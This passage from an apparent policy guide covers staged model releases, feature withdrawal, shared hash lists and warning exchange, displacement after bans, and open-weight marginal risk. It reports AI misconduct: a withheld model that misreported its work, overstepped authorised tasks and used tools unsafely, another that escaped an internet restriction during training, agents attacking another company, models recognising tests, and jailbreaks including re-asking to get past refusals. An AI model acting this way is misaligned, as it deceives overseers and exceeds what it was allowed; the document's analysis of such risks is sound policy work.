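In an early and much-discussed case, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019 because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then other researchers had built similar models, so a longer delay would have achieved less.

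The stages made sense because OpenAI was publishing weights and couldn't take them back. Developers that host their models can start with a few customers and widen access later, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview out of concern about its hacking ability.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 for a different reason. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex in October but shelved it after internal tests, according to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model used external tools when this was unsafe. OpenAI had to weigh the model's improved persistence with difficult tasks against the risk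 of unauthorised actions.

OpenAI had already released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, despite rating its hacking ability as critical. The two decisions can be reconciled because vetting can keep a dangerous ability away from most criminals, but it can't protect honest customers from a model that misreports its own work.

The public evidence for the decision is thin. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations but doesn't name them, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was or what threshold OpenAI applied. The decision is still more credible than most developers' safety claims because it delayed a product the company wanted to sell.

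Withholding a model from the public doesn't stop the developer from using it. The three news reports don't establish whether OpenAI's staff kept working with GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which leaves open what bar applies to internal use.

That question became urgent on 20 September, when a different OpenAI model that was supposed to have no internet access got around its restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added precautions. Withholding release couldn't have prevented this incident, because the model was still in training. An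 auditor should therefore ask separately what a developer allows its own staff and systems to do with a withheld model.

### Learn from TikTok Lite about timing

Platforms sometimes withdraw a feature. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a separate version of its app, in Spain and France. Its rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking content, following creators and inviting friends (EEAS, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*). The European Commission was concerned that this could be addictive. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU*, TikTok had launched the programme without first doing the risk assessment that the DSA requires. The Commission opened proceedings in April, and TikTok suspended the programme right afterwards. TikTok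 promised to withdraw it permanently from the EU, and on 5 August the Commission made that promise legally binding.

TikTok could stop the programme quickly because it ran on the company's own servers. How quickly someone can stop a product should influence how long to test it first. If testing would reveal any serious fault, delay is worthwhile when:

chance of a fault × harm per month × months until someone stops it > chance of no fault × benefit per month × months of delay

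Suppose a product brings its users 10 units of benefit a month, and there is a 20% chance of a fault that does 60 units of harm a month. Testing for three months would give up 0.8 × 10 × 3, or 24 units, of expected benefit. If the company could notice the fault and switch the product off within a month, the expected harm from launching at once would be 0.2 × 60 × 1, or 12 units, so it should launch. If noticing took six months, the expected harm would be 72 units, and it should test first. If the product were an open-weight model, which nobody can switch off, the expected harm would reach 288 units after two years and keep growing.

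In this calculation, a hosted model is similar to TikTok Lite because the developer can withdraw it in a day. But the formula assumes that harm builds up steadily. That is reasonable for compulsive scrolling, where stopping after a few weeks prevents most of the damage, but not for a model that can give one person dangerous instructions on its first day, because withdrawing the model doesn't erase the answer. Developers should rely on withdrawal for harms that accumulate, and on testing before launch for harms that a few answers could cause.

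TikTok's commitments also forbid it to launch another programme that would circumvent the withdrawal. AI developers have no comparable rule for models they decide to withhold, although they replace models every few months and could release a withheld one with small changes under a new number. OpenAI's Daybreak programme already offers a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI should publish that model's results on the two evaluations where GPT-6.1 Astra fell short.

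## Share warning signals between companies

When one company bans a user, that person can open an account with a competitor the same day, and a video that one platform deletes can appear on ten others. Platforms have exchanged information about such cases since about 2009, mostly as codes that identify known files. In March 2025, the largest AI companies signed their first agreement to share warnings.

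### How a shared list of files works

An ordinary hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing one pixel produces a completely different code. A perceptual hash describes roughly what a picture looks like, so near-identical pictures get near-identical codes. Companies use it in four steps:

1. A moderator at one company finds a forbidden picture, and software calculates its code.
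2. The company adds the code to a shared list, without the picture or the name of the person who posted it.
3. Other members calculate the code of each new upload and count the digits that differ from each code on the list.
4. If the count is no higher than a set threshold, the software reports a match and the member decides what to do.

A simplified version divides a picture into 16 squares and assigns 1 to each square brighter than the picture's average and 0 to the others.

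| Picture | Code | Digits that differ | Match at a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture on the list | 1110 1100 1100 1000 | 0 | Yes |
| Compressed copy | 1110 1100 1000 1000 | 1 | Yes |
| Copy with a logo in the corner | 1110 1100 1100 1011 | 2 | Yes |
| Unrelated photograph | 0110 1001 0110 1001 | 6 | No |
| Mirrored copy | 0111 0011 0011 0001 | 12 | No |

Raising the threshold to 12 would catch the mirrored copy but also the unrelated photograph, so it is better to add the mirrored copy's own code to the list.

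Codes this short would be useless in practice. About 1% of random 16-digit codes differ from any given code in three digits or fewer, so a list of 300 would flag nearly every innocent upload. PDQ, a free method from Meta, uses 256 digits and suggests treating codes as a match if they differ in 31 digits or fewer. Two random codes of that length differ in about 128 places, so chance matches are very rare. Mistakes are more likely with pictures that have little detail, such as a blank page, or when someone has put the wrong picture on the list.

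### The lists that platforms use

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find known images of child sexual abuse. It is still the most common method among members of the Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety. Of the 57 members that answered the group's 2025 survey, 37 used PhotoDNA and 13 used PDQ, according to its *Annual transparency report 2025*. Each method produces its own codes, which software can't compare with codes from other methods, so companies can miss a video that is already on someone else's list. To get round this, a joint project has calculated additional codes for more than 784,000 known abuse videos.

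Child-protection organisations supply most of these lists. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) had 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, all made from images and videos that a person had graded, according to its *All-time hash data*. In the United States, companies report abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which also keeps a list.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a list of hashes of terrorist material. At the end of 2024, the list held about 2.3 million hashes, representing about 408,000 distinct items, according to GIFCT's *Annual & Transparency Report 2024* (2025). GIFCT had 33 members by then, but only 24 services were using the list or preparing to. Seven more members joined in 2025, including TikTok and the AI company Anthropic, according to GIFCT's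 *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

StopNCII, which a British charity launched in 2021, lets adults protect their own intimate pictures. Software on the person's phone or computer calculates a code that identifies the picture, and only the code leaves the device. Participating platforms, such as Facebook, TikTok and Reddit, then look for matches. Nobody at StopNCII has seen the picture, so a platform should check a match before acting, in case the picture isn't intimate. The service also can't detect a deepfake unless the victim has a copy to calculate the code from. Each picture that Grok made was a new file, and platforms need a classifier to find new files.

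### What happened after Christchurch

On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the first attack live on Facebook. According to Facebook, fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast and about 4,000 saw the video before the company removed it. Nobody reported it until 12 minutes after the broadcast ended, and by then someone had posted a link to a copy elsewhere.

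Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, blocking more than 1.2 million of them at upload. No moderation team could have done that by hand. But roughly 300,000 copies got past the upload check, partly because people cut the video, added graphics or filmed it playing on another screen. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and shared the codes for these with GIFCT.

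A small platform could therefore start with 800 codes instead of waiting for users to find each version. But Facebook's figures cover only its own service, so they don't show how many copies the shared codes stopped elsewhere.

GIFCT later set up a procedure for attacks like this one. Under it, members alert one another and add the attacker's material to the list. GIFCT used its formal incident procedures four times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025.

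### Who decides what goes on the list

Outsiders can't inspect these lists, so they have to trust the members' judgement. Publishing the pictures would spread them, and a reader can't tell from the codes alone what the pictures show.

That judgement is fairly easy for child sexual abuse, which is illegal in nearly every country, but harder for terrorism. GIFCT originally accepted only material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list that covers al-Qaida and Islamic State, which left out far-right attackers like the one in Christchurch. In 2019 it added footage by attackers who record their violence, and after a review in 2021 it added manifestos and branded propaganda. About 91% of its hashes are now labelled with a type of behaviour, usually glorification. But the same clip can glorify an attack in one post and document it in another, and a hash contains no information about the caption.

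A mistake can also spread to every member. Suppose a company flags 1,000 accounts for abuse and shares them with ten other companies, but 20 of the accounts belong to innocent people. If each of the ten has six of these people as users and closes their accounts automatically, they lose 60 more accounts in total. If each company checks for itself first and catches four in five mistakes, they lose 12. BSR, a consultancy, assessed how the Tech Coalition's signal-sharing programme, Lantern, affects human rights. It warned that a person wrongly flagged would have to appeal to every company separately.

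Critics also worry that governments will press companies to add lawful material to the shared list, which could then disappear from many services without a court order. The risk grows with the list's scope, since "extremism" is easier to define broadly than child abuse.

The organisers have adopted several safeguards. Neither GIFCT nor Lantern lets a match trigger automatic action on another company's service. GIFCT publishes its criteria and asked a research centre at the University of Maryland to review them. Governments can't join Lantern, and the Tech Coalition's policy is to reject their requests for its data where possible. Three participants told it in 2024 that they had received such requests, according to its *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. One weakness is that only the company that uploaded a Lantern signal can remove it, so another company that discovers a mistake has to persuade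 the first to act.

### How Lantern shares more than files

Lantern started in 2023 because people who abuse children often find a victim on one service and move the conversation to another. Participants share hashes, web addresses, account details, code words and AI prompts through software that Meta hosts. The programme has 35 participants, including OpenAI, according to the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*. Banks and payment companies can receive signals but not send them.

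In a 2025 case, Meta shared signals from its investigation of a man who appeared to be selling abuse material. The payment company Block used them to identify 18 linked Cash App accounts, which it closed and reported. Block would have had difficulty recognising the payments on its own, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*.

The totals are harder to interpret:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
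|---|---|---|
| Signals shared | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| Of these, account details | About 53,000 | 6,941 |
| Companies that reported results | 10 | 26 |
| Accounts that they acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |

Companies shared over three times as many signals in 2025 but acted against less than a third as many accounts, even though more companies reported results. The drop in shared account details, which the Tech Coalition wants to reverse, probably explains part of this. In a 2024 pilot, one platform gave another the usernames of confirmed offenders, and the second acted on 73.5% of them. Reporting is voluntary and the companies' methods have changed, so the totals don't prove that Lantern became less effective. But the number of signals shared is a poor measure of such a programme, so anyone judging it should ask how many led to action.

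### What AI companies already exchange

The main channel for AI safety is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its director, Meserole (2026), told a US congressional hearing. All its members signed an agreement in March 2025, after a year of work with experts and lawyers on what it should cover, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

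- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in models or their safeguards, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them, along with details of who is responsible and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, hacking or acting without human control.

Members have exchanged information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum gives no figures comparable to Lantern's, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings members exchange or whether anyone fixes a model as a result.

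Members now also use the Forum to protect their products. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using it to share methods for detecting Chinese competitors that copy their models, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Competitors copy a model by sending it huge numbers of requests and training another model on the answers. This may require many accounts at several companies, in which case each company sees only part of the pattern.

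The agreement covers incidents caused by a company's own AI agents less clearly. Its threats category concerns people who attack models, but in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents attacked another company. A company could report such an agent as a capability of concern, but Hugging Face isn't a member, and the victim of an attack needs to know within hours.

Outside the Forum, OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on misuse they have stopped. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Companies that don't belong to any such group can read these reports, but they usually come out after the accounts have been closed and leave out details that would identify users.

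The most developed exchange of warning signals is in child safety. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. AI companies in the Tech Coalition have written a standard form for reporting AI-generated abuse material, with space for the prompt and the output. Lantern received 32,729 keywords and AI prompts in 2025, up from 367 a year earlier. It also received 5,641 signals about AI-generated abuse material, mostly links to "undressing" services, but all of them came from social media companies. The Tech Coalition plans a working group for companies that offer AI services.

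### Why a list of forbidden prompts would work badly

Hashes work because people repost the same files, and a known picture of child sexual abuse is illegal whoever uploads it. But a request for dangerous instructions can be worded in countless ways, which is already a problem for the classifiers described earlier. A company could compare prompts by meaning instead of exact wording, but a match would then flag everyone who asks the earlier question about household cleaners, whatever their intent.

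Shared lists still have some uses for AI. Jailbreaks circulate on forums, and many people paste them in unchanged, so a shared list of known jailbreaks would stop the least skilled attackers. Image generators can check uploaded photographs against the child-protection lists before editing them. Lantern's figures suggest that code words for child abuse are also specific enough to share.

For most other misuse, cyber security offers a better model. Security teams have long exchanged the addresses of hostile servers, samples of malicious software and descriptions of how particular groups operate. In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked such clues by how much trouble it causes attackers when defenders recognise them. File hashes came at the bottom because an attacker can change a file in seconds, and methods came at the top because attackers have to learn new ones. The same reasoning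 applies to AI companies:

| Signal | How easily an attacker can change it | Main risk of sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Text of a jailbreak | Very easily, by rewording it | A leak gives attackers a working method |
| E-mail address or username | Easily | Innocent people lose several accounts |
| Server address | Easily, for a small fee | Other customers may use the same server |
| Payment card or identity document | With some cost and trouble | It exposes sensitive personal data |
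| Method, such as splitting a task between accounts | Slowly | Other attackers may learn it |
| Weakness in a model | Only the developer can remove it | Attackers can use it until the developer does |

Warnings also need to arrive quickly. The fraudster in the earlier example made $5,000 a day from personalised e-mails. If a second AI company takes two weeks to notice the operation, the fraudster makes $70,000 through its service. If a warning leads the company to close the accounts after one day, the fraudster makes only $5,000 there. The company should still check what the accounts have done on its own service, as Lantern requires, but it may be unable to do so if it has agreed not to keep the customer's data.

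### Privacy, competition and leaks

Account details are personal data, so under EU data protection law a company needs a legal ground to share them, must share no more than necessary, and faces stricter limits on data about criminal offences. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally forbids communication services from disclosing the contents of messages, with an exception for reports to NCMEC. The Act is less strict about account records shared with another company, and how far it protects conversations with a chatbot is less settled. The safest approach is to share an identifier and a short reason, but not the conversation. Lantern also limits who sees the most sensitive signals, sending the details only to the company concerned when the suspected abuser is a child.

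Competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak is easy to defend because it helps both companies fix their products, but telling it what an unreleased model can do is harder to defend because this also reveals business plans. An agreement to turn away the same customers could amount to a boycott. This is another reason for each company to decide for itself what to do about an account, especially in cases of copying, where the accused may be a small competitor of the companies sharing the warning.

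Cyber security companies have had clearer legal protection. A 2015 US law shields them from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share technical signs of an attack, though since 2025 it has depended on temporary extensions. The law would probably cover a warning about a stolen password for an AI service, but it is a poor fit for a warning about a user who asks for help with a pathogen. Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing, and notes that cyber security has more mature practices. Legislators could help by defining which signals AI companies may exchange and for what purpose, as long as users keep a right to challenge mistakes.

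A leaked jailbreak collection would do more damage than a leaked hash list, because a jailbreak is ready to use, while a hash is very hard to turn back into a picture. A leaked hash list would still let people test altered copies of a picture until one no longer matched. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes three proposed tiers for the results of biological safety tests: public, shared with trusted experts, and private. A similar division would suit jailbreaks. The finder could give the full text only to developers whose models it affects, describe the general method to other members, and publish an account once the developers have fixed their models. Smaller developers outside the Forum should also be able to receive the full text, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on theirs.

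## Estimate what users will do instead

Warnings shared between services make it harder for a banned user to start again elsewhere, but some people will still find a service that accepts them. This movement of users or activity after a restriction is called displacement. If enough of the harm moves too, the restriction can fail to reduce total harm or even increase it.

### Subtract the harm that moves

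A simple formula gives the balance:

Net benefit = harm prevented on the restricted service − (share of users who switch × harm they would do elsewhere if all of them switched)

Suppose a forum's members do 1,000 units of harm a month, and its host bans the forum. If they all moved to a site without moderators, they would do 1,500 units a month, but only 30% of them move. The ban therefore reduces harm by 1,000 − 0.3 × 1,500, or 550 units a month.

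Suppose an AI company blocks a group of fraudsters who do 1,000 units of harm a month with its model, and 95% of them switch to an open-weight model that writes equally good e-mails. Nobody monitors their use of that model or closes their accounts, so the group would do 1,100 units of harm a month if all of them switched. The net benefit of the block is 1,000 − 0.95 × 1,100, or −45, so it slightly increases the total harm.

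A restriction reduces total harm if the share of users who switch to an alternative is less than the harm prevented per user divided by the harm per user on the alternative. That limit is 67% for the forum and 91% for the fraudsters.

The share of users who switch should be weighted by harm, because they are often the most active. If the 30% who leave the forum cause 60% of its harm, the net benefit falls from 550 units to 100. Some members may already have used the other site, so only the harm they add there after the ban counts.

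### What happened to banned communities

In 2015 Reddit closed several communities for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate and the racist r/CoonTown. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) studied the effects using over 100 million Reddit posts and comments. More of the affected users left Reddit than expected, and those who stayed reduced their hate speech by at least 80%. Attempts to set up replacement communities on Reddit failed. The study covers only Reddit, so it can't show what the people who left did elsewhere.

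*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studies two Reddit communities that moved to standalone websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a misogynist forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of the pro-Trump r/The_Donald from posting. Leaders in both communities organised the moves. The researchers compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it. They fitted a trend line to each period and measured the drop between the two lines.

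On the pro-Trump site, daily posts fell by 55% of their earlier average, active users by 65% and newcomers by 30%. On the incel site, posts fell by 73%, and the estimated falls in users and newcomers were larger than their earlier averages, which can happen when a community is growing quickly at the time of a ban.

These figures describe the drop at the time of the move. The paper's totals for the full 120 days are less encouraging. The pro-Trump community made about 2.95 million posts before the move and 2.67 million after it, a fall of only 10%. The incel community's posts rose by 15%, from about 358,000 to 411,000, even though the number of people posting fell from 18,088 to 2,270. The totals include some days the researchers excluded from their trend lines because of spam or unusual bursts of activity. Activity on the pro-Trump site also rose sharply during the protests after George Floyd's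 killing in May 2020.

The new sites had more posts per user mainly because the most active members had moved. The researchers matched identical usernames across the sites. The matched r/The_Donald users had averaged 127 posts on Reddit, compared with 37 for all members. After the move, the typical matched user posted about 43% less. This suggests that the ban didn't provoke committed members into posting more, although the matching missed anyone who had changed their name.

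Toxicity followed a different pattern. Software rated the toxicity of posts containing terms for the communities' favourite targets, such as "leftist". On the pro-Trump site, the toxic share of these posts jumped by 42% of its earlier average, then slowly declined. On the incel site, it didn't change significantly.

The number of toxic posts can fall even when their share rises. If total posts fall by 55% and the toxic share rises by 42%, the number of toxic posts falls by about 36%. If total posts fall by only 10%, with the same rise in share, the number of toxic posts rises by about 28%. Both results are rough, and the second is probably too high because members also used the terms less often after the move.

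### What happened to banned people and sites

After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) compared followers of the removed accounts with non-followers in a panel of more than 500,000 active users. Less misinformation circulated after the removals, including among the followers. The number of panel members sharing QAnon conspiracy theories dropped from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks. However, the removals came so soon after the attack that the study can't determine how much of the decline each caused.

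A fall on Twitter could still mean that the audience had moved. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) addresses this by measuring interest across the web after 165 bans of 101 influencers. It estimated that, a year later, Google searches for them were 63% lower and views of their Wikipedia pages 43% lower than they would have been without the bans. This suggests that many followers don't move with influencers who reopen their channels elsewhere.

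Users who do move may become more dependent on the new service. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) found that on Gettr, a social network popular with the American right, users banned from Twitter were more active and more likely to stay than similar users who still had Twitter accounts. The comparison covers only verified users, and it doesn't measure whether their total activity across both services rose.

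Closing an entire site can work less well than changing its rules. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, another network popular with the right, in January 2021. The study of influencers cites research finding that the shutdown didn't reduce Parler users' overall use of fringe platforms. Parler later returned with stricter rules, and *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that toxicity fell on every measure it used. Users also shared fewer conspiracy and pseudoscience articles, but more links to questionable sources overall. Some users had moved to Rumble, Gab and Telegram, and the 2023 study doesn't cover what they posted there.

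These studies measure three different outcomes:

| Restriction | Reach | Activity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit closes communities, 2015 | – | More users left than expected | Hate speech fell by at least 80% among those who stayed |
| r/Incels moves, 2017 | Fewer newcomers | Posts down 73% at first, up 15% over four months | No clear change |
| r/The_Donald moves, 2020 | Newcomers down 30% | Posts down 55% at first, down 10% over four months | Toxic share of posts about targets up 42% at first |
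| Twitter removes 70,000 accounts, 2021 | Less misinformation circulated | – | – |
| Platforms ban influencers | Searches down 63% | – | – |
| Amazon stops hosting Parler, 2021 | – | No fall in use of fringe platforms | – |
| Parler tightens its rules | – | – | Fell |

The most relevant column depends on the harm. A rumour about polling hours needs a large audience to do much harm, so a ban that cuts reach helps even if the rumour's author posts as much as before. Reach matters less for a group that plans harassment or violence, because a small and more hostile core may be enough to carry it out.

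### Compare a model with what people could use instead

AI developers face a similar argument, that a refusal is pointless if a search engine or another model will answer. This is a good argument for questions about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, since the warning is on the bottle. It is weaker when the model does more than find published information, such as explaining why an experiment failed.

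The dispute is about marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models, with either closed models or older technology as the baseline. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps, which also work for a refusal.

A finding from October 2026 makes a useful example. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users hadn't yet received them. The six steps might look like this:

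1. Specify the threat. A criminal reads a published fix, works out which flaw it repairs and attacks people who haven't received the update.
2. Assess the existing risk. Skilled people could already do this without an open-weight model, so the assessor needs to know how long it took them and what it cost.
3. Assess the existing defences. Browsers update themselves, which limits how long the flaw remains useful.
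4. Show what the model adds. Epoch AI's attacks worked on six Firefox releases, but the assessor still needs to compare the results with what a closed model or an unaided expert could do.
5. Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against. The browser's maker might shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it.
6. State the uncertainties. The test doesn't show how many criminals would spend the $1,000, or how often they would succeed against real users.

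Kapoor and colleagues found that research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, was not enough to establish the marginal risk. Without that evidence, people can disagree about whether supporters of release must show that a model is safe or opponents must show that it adds danger. Randomised trials that compare people with and without a model can reduce the uncertainty about marginal risk.

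The choice of baseline can greatly change a mitigation's estimated benefit. In the earlier bioweapon example, a model raised each person's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 and added 1,000 expected deaths a year. If it refused every dangerous request and everyone switched to an open-weight model that raised the chance to 1.5 in 10,000, the added deaths would fall to 250 a year. If the open-weight model raised it to 2.9 in 10,000, they would fall only to 950.

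If the baseline moves with each release, an assessor can also miss a growing danger. Suppose five companies release models one after another, and each raises the chance by 0.4 in 10,000 compared with the one before. Each release adds 200 expected deaths a year, which may look tolerable, but together they add 1,000. An assessor should therefore compare each release with what was available on a fixed date, as well as with the best model already available.

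*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison made at release isn't enough to establish how much harm will follow. Users can fine-tune an open-weight model to weaken its safeguards, and stronger reasoning makes a jailbroken model more useful for misuse. Models have also become better at recognising tests, so pre-release results may be misleading. The framework recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a new evaluation.

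### Check how far behind the alternatives are

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on its index, which combines results from many benchmarks, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If open-weight models matched the best closed ones, the argument against refusing users who can run them would be strong.

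AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, looked only at hacking. It found that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In the main example, a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because there were fewer of them than tasks and the networks had no active defenders.

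The two models AISI tested came out before open-weight developers had responded to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, closed models that made unusually large gains in hacking in April 2026. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will catch up with those gains. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models. GLM-5.3 then came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test on Chrome, as described earlier. In October, Epoch AI's broader measure of hacking ability put it six to seven months behind the best closed models.

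If a closed model refuses to help a hacker, the hacker can therefore turn to an open-weight model that is roughly half a year behind. That gap matters when the newest model can do something its predecessors can't. Refusing a particular task helps less once an open-weight model can do it equally well, but by then the developer will usually have a stronger model with new abilities to restrict.

Even then, removing the safeguard may bring little benefit. Anthropic's latest classifiers, for instance, are cheap to run and block very little ordinary traffic. Such a safeguard can be worth keeping even if it stops only the people who won't bother to switch. A blunt restriction like Fable 5's original biology block is harder to justify on those grounds.

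### Where the argument has entered the rules

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* accepts this argument in the case of theft. Commitment 6 of the July 2025 text requires companies to protect their most capable models against theft and unauthorised access, but exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. This is sound because thieves gain little by stealing a model worse than one they could get for free. If downloadable models continue to lag behind the leading ones by as much as they do now, a leading model might qualify for the exemption about half a year after its release.

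The exemption doesn't specify which capabilities have to be inferior. A model might be worse than an open-weight one at most tasks but better at designing viruses, and a company should protect such a model. The exemption covers only security. Commitment 5, on measures such as refusals and filters, has no such exemption, and Measure 4.2 lets a company proceed only if it judges the risks from its own model acceptable.

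OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies go further. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI has since described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

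Anthropic's first policy went further. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

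Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July 2026, separates what the company expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first part includes keeping classifiers against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its original ones. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own, but it has adopted some commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. In April, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

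OpenAI's clause allows it to use weaker safeguards when a rival is careless. Anthropic's conditional commitments require it to use stronger ones when its rivals are careful, but its industry-wide recommendations no longer bind it if those rivals ignore them.

### The danger that all standards fall

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism when it appeared. One objection is that each company can cite another's weaker safeguards to justify weakening its own, until nobody has strong safeguards. Suppose three companies block 90% of dangerous requests, and a fourth releases a similar model that blocks 40%. The three could drop to 50% and still be more protective than the fourth. If a fifth company then entered at 20%, they could drop to 30%.

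OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it becomes easier to meet as other models become less safe. When people can already get dangerous help from several other models, one more adds little risk. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the condition.

Anthropic replies that holding back alone can make the world less safe. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is reasonable for pausing the development of new models, where a delay could make a company lose its lead, but much less convincing for a classifier that barely slows the product. A company doesn't need a competitor clause for safeguards it can maintain whatever its rivals do.

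Another reply is that conditional promises can raise standards, because a company may accept an expensive safeguard if it knows its rivals will do the same. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* summarises Anthropic's version as a plan to at least match competitors' strong safety measures, but objects that the company can still proceed if it makes a considerable effort to match them and fails. It also points out that Anthropic promises extra caution when it leads, which depends on a judgement about who is ahead.

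Anthropic says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Until that happens, a company that lowers a safeguard because of a rival should name the rival's model and the harm, and publish tests showing that people can already get equivalent help from that model. An outsider could then check whether the rival's model is as capable as the company claims, and whether the company has lowered the safeguard for more than that harm.

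### What a user loses by switching

People who need an audience usually lose more when they have to move to another site. A banned influencer can open a new account in minutes but can't make their followers come along. Even a group that moves together may lose the opponents it liked to provoke. The study of Gettr suggests that contact with opponents may be part of Twitter's appeal for far-right users. Spread controls can therefore reduce harm even when every banned person finds another site.

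A person who switches AI models can pursue the same goal without anyone else having to switch. They lose some quality, time and convenience, but may pay less. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got round this by asking again. A competent hacker will accept some extra setup to use such a model, unless the attack needs the newest one.

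Convenience matters more to casual users than to determined ones. Apps that undress people in photographs existed long before Grok's edit button, but the button still brought a surge of such images. Many of the people who made them would probably not have looked for a specialist app, so blocking the function would have prevented harm. A developer should estimate separately how many casual users and how many determined ones would switch to another tool. If casual users do most of the harm, a simple refusal can prevent much of it, but if a few determined people do most of it, the developer needs to test the models they would use instead.

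## Act where no single party can see or stop the use

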